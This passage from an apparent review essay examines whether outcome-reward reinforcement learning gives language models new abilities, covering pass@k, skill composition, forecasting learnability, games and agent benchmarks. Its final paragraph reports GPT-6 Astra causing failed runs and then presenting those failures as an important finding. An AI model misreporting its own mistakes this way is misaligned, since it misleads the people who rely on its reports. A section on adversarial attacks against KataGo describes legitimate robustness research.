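The paper's subtitle claims that every pass@1 gain brings a loss, which is broader than what the theorem proves. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can concentrate on it without losing anything. Even when another strategy is best for some problems, concentrating on a good all-round strategy doesn't guarantee a loss, because it may solve those problems almost as often. If a frequently successful strategy also covers the hardest problems, performance on some easier problem may fall without any crossover.

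Liu's theoretical model assumes that the strategies and their success rates are fixed, and that training only changes how often the policy uses each one. The conclusion that reinforcement learning can't widen what a language model is able to solve is therefore built into the assumptions. The theorem explains how amplification can reduce coverage, but it can't establish whether training also improves a strategy or assembles a new one.

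### What pass@k can and can't measure

A correct final answer may be a lucky guess. On a yes-or-no question, ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a high pass@1024 on such problems still doesn't prove that a model can reason its way to the answer.

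Yue and colleagues checked whether models were guessing correct answers by reading solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. The base model then had valid reasoning for five of six hard problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore accounts for some of the base models' successes on the hardest problems, but doesn't explain their results in general. Programming is less vulnerable to guessing because a program has to pass many tests.

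Finite sampling causes the opposite error. A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Yang compares two problems with success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. In 256 attempts at each, the model would probably solve neither. In 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first problem and 4% for the second. A curve measured up to k = 256 is therefore weak evidence of what happens at k = 4,096.

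If k is large enough, a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts also counts the same under pass@k as one it solves every time. This is reasonable when a program can check every attempt, but an agent that must act on its first answer gets no benefit from a correct one it might have given later.

### Starting with few successes or none

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of the base model by changing its success rate before reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. They trained one copy of the model on the correct solution, left another unchanged, and trained a third to make the correct solution less likely. The table's columns are these three starting models,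 and its first row gives their success rates before reinforcement learning.

| | Trained towards the solution | Unmodified | Trained away from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0% |
| After 0/1 outcome reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After process reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 128 attempts. The unmodified model rose from 5 successes (3.92%) to 13 (10.2%), which chance could almost explain. With outcome reward alone, the starting success rate made a large difference.

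The starting success rate wasn't the only thing that mattered, though. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B started at 3.52%, slightly below the unmodified model's 3.92% on the AIME problem, yet 0/1 reward brought it to 99.9%. A shortage of successes doesn't fully explain the poor result on the AIME problem, because at a success rate of 3.92%, almost half of all groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success.

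For the process reward, another language model checked five steps of the solution. Those steps together earned 0.6, while the correct answer earned 1. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second 51, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. An answer of 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, also earned 0.6. The model in the last column averaged a reward of about 0.6 without ever giving the correct answer, so it had learned only to collect the partial credit.

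The AIME experiment doesn't establish Clay and colleagues' conclusion that detailed rewards can teach behaviours the base model almost never produces. With a 3.92% success rate, the unmodified model would have a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' standard it could already solve it. The model that started at 0% stayed there. Because training and testing used the same problem, the models may also have learned its answer instead of a method, although Clay and colleagues did find valid solutions that differed from the one in the training data.

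*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that outcome reward can teach a new capability. It turns Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry, into a programming task with an invented syntax and newly generated puzzles, so the solutions couldn't have appeared in pretraining text. A typical puzzle requires a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain colour sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed on all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

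Training with 0/1 reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. The score improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of the programs passing every test. They then switched back to 0/1 reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. After that it rose sharply, and the trained model solved nearly all of the test puzzles.

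Training still had a signal during the flat period. Each step used 768 programs, so 450 steps produced about 346,000. Even a success rate of 0.01% would have yielded about 35 complete successes. One possible explanation for the delayed rise is Huang and colleagues' theory that large jumps in difficulty cause long plateaus.

The share of tests passed is still an outcome reward, though a finer one, because it depends only on the finished program. Sun and colleagues' result therefore shows that outcome reward can take a model from no observed successes to near-perfect performance if partial results earn credit at the start. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, the base model's average success rate was probably below about 0.025%, but not necessarily zero. In other tasks from the same benchmark, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of skills, but did badly when a problem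 needed a qualitatively different approach.

Reinforcement learning may also extend what a model can do without giving partial credit. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports training a trillion-parameter base model directly on problems with checkable answers. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, in which the model gets more reliable at what it can already do.

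The early rise could also have happened because training taught the model to finish and correctly format answers to problems it could already solve. Yang found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, an extreme case, ran past the token limit in 78% of its answers. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than it at every k up to 128, and learning to stop must account for part of that lead. Tang and colleagues' training also rewarded correct formatting and gradually allowed longer answers. Testing whether training taught the model to solve new problems would require giving the early model enough tokens to finish and checking its unfinished or badly formatted answers by hand.

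### Combining skills the model already has

A new ability can be a combination of old ones. A model that can double each letter of a word and can reverse a word may still fail when it has to do both, turning "cat" into "ccaatt" and then into "ttaacc". Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning teaches models to make such combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a model can learn to compose elementary skills it already has.

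*Select and Improve* reports a different outcome for chains of calculations in which each part needed the result of the one before. The models first learned from worked examples, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Performance on these longer chains improved substantially if the worked examples included two-part problems, but not at all if they covered only single calculations, even though the model had the separate skills.

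The two results might both be right. If a model sometimes carries a result over to the next calculation, it will occasionally solve a whole chain, and outcome reward can reinforce that. Otherwise it has no successes to learn from, however good it is at the separate parts. Measuring how often each model solves a composed problem before reinforcement learning would test this explanation.

Training a model on separate skills often does not teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical skills, models trained on two skills often scored above 69% on each one but mostly failed on problems that needed both. When a problem required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on single skills may not prepare a model for tasks that combine them,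 but that training on combined tasks improves the single skills too.

Training on combined problems can carry over to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested models on chains of three. The table gives accuracy averaged over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained with pairs |
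|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gains are large, but the models trained on single problems already solved many of the three-part chains. Average accuracy can't show whether the models learned a new skill or came to use an old one more reliably.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions in the Countdown game, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and produce tree shapes they hadn't seen before. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and trees with most of the calculations on the right-hand side remained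 difficult. Answer length alone wouldn't explain this pattern, because trees of the same depth differed in difficulty. The models seem to have reused smaller calculations in new arrangements.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so no solution is strictly impossible for its base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they rely on what a base model can do in a realistic number of attempts, up to about a thousand. Clay and colleagues use a looser standard when they present a rise from 3.92% to 92.2% as new behaviour. Tang and colleagues say that models discover new reasoning patterns early in training, but also that these patterns were dormant in the base model and that pretraining sets a "rigid upper bound". The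 same rise in pass@1024 could be described as discovering new patterns or as activating dormant ones.

The sides also differ on whether to count complete solutions or their parts. In the earlier example, a base model solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail in 1,024. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 99%, the model solves the whole problem 82% of the time. Measured by pass@1024, this is a new capability, even though the model could already perform every step. Either way, the change is large for anyone using the model, but the base model barrier still applies to training on the 20-step problems alone.

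Other disagreements are about facts, and some of these now have answers. The Manufactoria experiment is a clear exception to Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning doesn't enable models to solve new problems, even by their own standard of repeated sampling. However, longer training doesn't reliably expand what a model can do. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that prolonged training helps on puzzles where the base model does poorly, but in Yang's tests the same approach lost more competition problems than it gained when the model had 128 attempts at each.

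It is unclear how often ordinary training produces abilities like the one in Manufactoria, where the researchers chose a single family of puzzles and designed the reward to get past the initial failure. Huang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that found the largest gains on problems just beyond what the model could already do. Mixed training sets may contain such problems by chance, but which problems these are changes as the model improves. Most of the pass@k comparisons here used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the trillion-parameter run has no published comparison of individual problems before and after training. Such a comparison would need thousands of attempts per problem, a generous token limit and a check of the reasoning.

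## Can one tell before training whether a task will be learned?

If reinforcement learning helps most with problems just beyond what a model can already do, testing the base model should show which problems those are. The simplest test is to count how often the base model solves the task. If it never succeeds, one can still check whether it can do each step of the task separately.

### Complete solutions and their parts

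*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) combines the two tests. Full-solution support is the chance that the base model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage measures how well the model performs each component skill, or primitive, when the prompt supplies the right starting point and names the operation. Qu scores a task by its least reliable primitive, because one weak step can make the whole solution fail. The two measurements define three regimes.

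| Regime | Complete solutions | Primitives | Expected effect of outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Large gain in pass@1, little change in pass@k at large k |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | New combinations if some attempts succeed, otherwise nothing |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one is missing | Little until the model has learned the missing skill |

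If a model solves a task but fails the tests of its supposed primitives, Qu suspects the tests or the list of primitives.

The protocol requires the tester to finish all measurements before training. The tester collects verified solutions from people, stronger models or programs, splits them into steps, and tests the base model on each step and on the whole task. The tester also gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest correctly. If this raises its success rate a lot, the model may have the skills but be unable to combine them.

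Qu tried this on two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. Qu first trained versions of three small models on different sets of worked examples, then gave them all the same GRPO training. GRPO rewarded an attempt only if every intermediate string and the final string were correct. The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO.

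| Worked examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

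The models trained separately on F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any combination in 9,600 attempts. Two of the three then learned nothing from GRPO. The third, Gemma, did learn, perhaps because it could already solve a few of the training problems. According to its logs, before GRPO it had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000.

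In these results, full-solution support predicts improvement better than primitive coverage does. All nine versions with at least one success in the initial test improved, and eight of the nine without one did not, so predicting improvement from an initial success is right in 17 of 18 cases. Predicting improvement whenever both primitives are reliable is right in only 13. The versions that saw G only inside 300 combinations improved despite scoring 1% or less on G alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that primitive coverage adds any predictive power. Primitive coverage may still help in choosing a remedy, since 100 combinations were enough for models that already knew both operations but not for models that knew only F.

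### A 20-step task

In the earlier example of a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million rollouts. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in 87.

| Accuracy per step | Rollouts per success | Groups of 16 with a success | Expected successes in 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 0.0015% | 0.1 |
| 60% | 27,000 | 0.06% | 4 |
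| 70% | 1,253 | 1.3% | 80 |
| 80% | 87 | 17% | 1,153 |
| 90% | 8 | 87% | 12,158 |

A developer who runs 100,000 rollouts would probably see no successes with a 50% success rate per step and more than a thousand with 80%. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore make an unreachable task learnable. Better error correction alone can provide that improvement. A model that still makes a mistake on half the steps, but notices and fixes three out of five of those mistakes, also reaches 80%.

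The same arithmetic means that a small error in measured step accuracy can change a forecast greatly. If a model gets 80% of 250 single-step trials right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 85%. At 75%, it would succeed in one rollout in 315, and at 85%, one in 26. Step accuracy must also be measured in the middle of real attempts. Qu's models scored almost perfectly on single operations, and multiplying those scores would have wrongly predicted that they could solve almost every combination.

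Now suppose that successive base models reach 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy per step, and that each tries 500 such tasks once. The expected numbers of solved tasks are 0, 0, 0.4, 6 and 61. Per-step accuracy improves steadily, but the number of solved tasks stays near zero for three generations and then rises suddenly. Reinforcement learning would make the rise steeper because it can start working only at about that point. A forecaster who tracked per-step accuracy would have had some warning, but one who saw only the failures would have had little, since 500 failures in a row are compatible with a per-step accuracy of up to 77%.

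Curves within a single training run can mislead in the same way. In the film quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps before it learned the quotation. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% reached only 10%. With a reward for partial matches, the smaller model reached nearly 50%, so its poor result under 0/1 reward wasn't a permanent limit. Sun and colleagues' coding experiment had an even longer plateau before performance rose suddenly.

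If every rollout failed, a flat curve is little evidence about whether the model could learn the task. If thousands of groups contained both successes and failures and the curve still didn't move, there is more reason to think this kind of training doesn't work on the task, as with hidden parities.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports problems of this second kind, which models failed to learn despite producing correct rollouts during training. It attributes the failure to flawed internal representations, because these problems' gradients differ from those of other problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) casts doubt on how such problems are identified. From the same candidates, 74 problems counted as unlearnable under one published rule and 228 under another way of combining the same kind of measurements. Hard problems also have fewer correct rollouts,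 which makes their gradients noisier. When the comparison used equal numbers of correct rollouts, the gap in gradient similarity between easy and unlearnable problems shrank from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5.

### Which starting model will do best?

Developers often train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and they tend to start reinforcement learning from the most accurate version. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this habit on hundreds of models using seven mathematics benchmarks. They found that the most accurate version often doesn't do best after reinforcement learning. For example, repeating the same worked solutions eight times gave higher accuracy than repeating them twice, but a worse final result. Training on the shortest solutions also raised accuracy quickly but left less to gain afterwards.

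Pass@64 and held-out loss predicted the final result better. Held-out loss measures how poorly the model predicts worked solutions it hasn't trained on. It rises when a model starts to memorise its examples, even while benchmark accuracy is still improving. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy after reinforcement learning, where 1 means the measurement put all the models in the right order.

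| What varied between models | Model | Accuracy before | Pass@64 before | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training on one dataset | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of dataset | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Held-out loss can't rank models trained on different datasets, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. Predicting a score is also harder than predicting a ranking. When the amount of training varied, pass@64 explained 87% of the variation in final scores for Llama but only 57% for Mistral. Kang and colleagues could make these predictions only after running reinforcement learning on half of the models and fitting a line to the results. They tested only mathematics and GRPO, and they left Qwen3 out of the numerical comparison because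 its final results barely depended on the earlier training.

Similar patterns appear when the amount of pretraining varies. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that checkpoints with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games and then on puzzles with a 0/1 reward. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, depending on how much computing power was used for reinforcement learning. A smaller test with a one-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same tendency. The chess models all learned from the same kind of data and differed mainly in size and length of training, so these results don't contradict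 the earlier example in which a model with lower loss had worse coverage.

### Which problems will improve?

Predicting how one model will do on individual problems is much harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 versions of two small base models, each trained with reinforcement learning or a similar method, on up to 1,532 competition problems. The main analysis covers problems that the base model solved at least once but in fewer than about one in ten attempts.

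Mostly the same problems improved in training runs by different groups. From this agreement, Duan estimated that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. The base model's success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one base model and 0.29 for the other. The best measurement or combination of measurements available before training explained only 30% of the predictable variation for the first model and 24% for the second. Descriptions of the problems, such as the topic, the number of steps and whether they needed a key insight, explained 2%.

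The results of an earlier training run on the same base model predicted the gains in a new run better than all the advance measurements combined. Their correlation with the gains was 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the measurements. But the gains of the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, so a list of problems that reinforcement learning couldn't fix in one model is a poor guide to what it will fix in another.

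These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' findings, because they predicted average accuracy after training, not gains on single problems. Final accuracy is easier to predict because a model that starts ahead tends to finish ahead. Duan also found final accuracy easier to predict, and the advance measurements explained 54% and 58% of its predictable variation.

Another option is to do a short trial run. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics problems. Among problems with similar initial success rates, the model improved steadily on some and stayed flat or got worse on others. A run that used much less compute, on a sample of the problems, ranked them by late-stage reward in nearly the same order as the full run, with a correlation of 0.88.

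All of these predictions need enough samples. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found that difficulty labels based on 8 to 16 rollouts per problem had an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73 when remeasured, and projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems. It may still be able to solve some of these, since 64 failures don't rule out a low success rate.

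### How far ahead can a training curve be projected?

Once a run has started to improve, its later progress is easier to predict. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the success rate R to the amount of computing power C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead fitted a power law to the failure rate and used smaller models to predict how efficiently a larger one would learn. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the S-shaped curve against one that rises by the same amount each time computing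 power doubles.

| Study | Fitted to | Checked at | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 200 training steps | 350 training steps | nearly 2 |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | models up to 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | 2.25 |

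The predictions were close, but they did not extrapolate far. By comparison, Khatri and colleagues note that the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Their fits predict success on held-out problems from the training collection. Cheng and colleagues also tested other kinds of tasks and found the forecasts reliable for mathematics but brittle for coding and planning. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics brought only small gains in coding and science, and that the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

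The ceiling is hard to estimate from early results. For example, suppose two curves start at zero with B = 2, one with a ceiling of 60% and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, the other with a ceiling of 30% and C_mid = 7,000. Both are at about 2.3% after 2,000 GPU-hours, but after 100,000 they are at 59% and 30%. For this reason, Shen and colleagues didn't try to estimate ceilings from most of their chess runs. The choice of formula also matters when extrapolating far beyond the data, since a power law for the failure rate implies that the model will eventually make no mistakes.

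These fits can't predict when a flat curve will start to rise. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get stable results, and their success rate is an average over 1,000 problems. Such an average can rise smoothly even if the model learns each problem suddenly, because the jumps happen at different times.

### What defeats prediction

Qu invented the string task and so could list its primitives. For most real tasks, nobody knows the right list, and different ways of splitting a solution give different scores. Even a correct list can mislead, as it did with the models that used G inside a combination but failed it on its own.

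A model may also find a solution that the forecaster didn't consider. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, and had a language model classify the methods. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster. The base model may sometimes use these methods too, since a method it uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. But a forecast that overlooks them can be far too low. If the 20-step task also has a five-step solution, a model that gets half its steps right succeeds once in 32 rollouts instead of once in a million.

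Guessable answers inflate pass@k, making a task look more learnable than it is. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that rewarding lucky answers can also reinforce wrong reasoning. In one example, a model that consistently chooses the wrong subtask still earns a reward half the time, and if the base model rarely chooses the right one, training reinforces the wrong choice. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of correct answers.

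*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proposes a measurement that guessing can't inflate. The method rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and counts the training steps until this reward almost never matches the truth. Among seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the number of steps predicted these gains at least as well as pass@k.

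Finally, a forecast applies only to the training method it assumes. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling of one method from 52% to 61% just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Partial credit, as in the Manufactoria experiment, can make a bigger difference.

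## What follows for forecasts of uneven agent competence?

Outcome reward can't teach a guessing policy a hidden parity or a long task that the policy never completes. According to the "hardness account" of uneven competence, AI agents will also be weak at real tasks with a similar structure. This account applies only if developers train on the task with outcome reward alone, without easier versions or worked solutions, and the agent can't get around the difficulty by running code or keeping notes. GPT-5-Thinking found hidden parities when it could run code, so even the textbook case isn't a weakness for an agent that can program. Whether the account predicts anything about deployed agents depends on how trained systems perform.

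### Games that are hard for people

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the game by self-play. By August 2025 it had won 15, lost 1 and drawn 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

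Ataraxos shifts probability towards decisions that lead to wins, much as REINFORCE does. In games with hidden information, this kind of training tends to cycle through strategies, because the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. Ataraxos therefore starts with large updates and a strong penalty that restrains the policy, then reduces both together. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search tests moves against those predictions.

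*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an earlier program, DeepNash, reached the level of human experts without search. According to Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash cost millions of dollars and still fell short of the best human players. By 2025, a better training method had overcome the barrier of hidden information on this scale at a small fraction of the cost, although a forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have expected that barrier to last.

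Even a much simpler method can be enough. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. They used an ordinary policy gradient and rewarded only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

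By contrast, Zhou and Riis's program failed at seven-heap Nim, which has only 645,120 positions. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the learner wins roughly half of all decided games at every level of skill, and a sampling failure can't occur. Learning then depends on whether a better move raises the chance of winning while the player's other moves are still poor. Capturing a valuable piece in Stratego probably helps even a clumsy player, but an almost correct nim-sum gives no advantage in Nim. This explanation for the different results is a conjecture based on theory, and neither experiment tested it.

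The two standards also differ. Zhou and Riis compared their program with perfect play, while Ataraxos only had to beat people, and a Stratego player can be the best in the world despite making many small mistakes.

Within software engineering, the time a task takes people is a better guide to how hard it is for AI, but an uneven one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

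### Problems that nobody had solved

Models can also solve problems that every human expert has failed to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its models. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights several of them. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is intractable. Another proves that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. A third solves a quantum computing problem that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected.

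In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The formal version is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the result using two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a power of the table's size. The permanent has a very similar formula, but the number of operations it needs grows faster than any power.

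No training text contained these proofs, but coverage depends on whether a model can produce a correct solution, and it may be able to assemble one from known parts. A program can also check a formal proof's lemmas separately, so a search can get feedback long before the proof is complete. A forecaster who treated "no known solution" as "no coverage" would have missed both points and wrongly ruled these proofs out.

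The other mistake is to confuse learning a task with solving it once. A success rate of one in a million is too low for a model to learn from outcome reward, but one correct proof is enough to solve an open problem, if the developer can run enough attempts and a checker can recognise the proof. The base model barrier is a limit on training and doesn't determine what a model can find with enough search.

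These results don't give a success rate, because a list of 372 solved problems leaves out the ones the models failed to solve. They refute the claim that AI systems can't solve open problems, but they are little help in predicting which problem AI systems will solve next.

### Gaps behind a high average

A system that beats the best people may still play badly in some positions. KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's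 help.

KataGo isn't even a champion by Zhou and Riis's definition, since it loses from the standard starting position. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-built positions that contain the weakness, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

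The ring resembles the cycle task, where no small part of the input reveals whether two points are connected. A simpler explanation is that strong players rarely build such rings, so self-play produced few examples. The failed defences count against the simplest version of this explanation, because plenty of examples didn't permanently remove the weakness. Researchers found the weakness by training an attacker, and neither explanation had led anyone to predict it.

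Ataraxos could have similar gaps. Its twenty games against Niemeijer were a much weaker test than training an attacker against it for as long as necessary would be. Niemeijer did have good reason to look for a weakness, because he knew that the program wouldn't adapt to his play and he earned an extra $100 for each win.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how a gap in competence can arise from training data alone. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles, but when given a puzzle one move from completion, it made several wrong moves and lost. It also failed to stop when the puzzle was already solved. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

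Only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million training puzzles would contain about 0.33 of them on average. The model saw nearly solved boards at the end of every solution in training, but it almost certainly never started from one. It learned only by imitation, so outcome reward can't have caused the problem. The task isn't intrinsically hard either, and adding a modest number of easy puzzles to the training data would probably have fixed the problem.

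### Agents at work

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year.

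Forecasts of this number have tended to be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 prediction that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March the best estimate had risen from five hours to about 12. By November the models had reached roughly a working week, or about 40 hours, which was the top of Cotra's range. This comparison is approximate because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

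The models did much worse at tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tried to automate its own employees' work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graded against the standards for human staff, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, and both did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then reported these failures as an important finding about the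 models it was testing.

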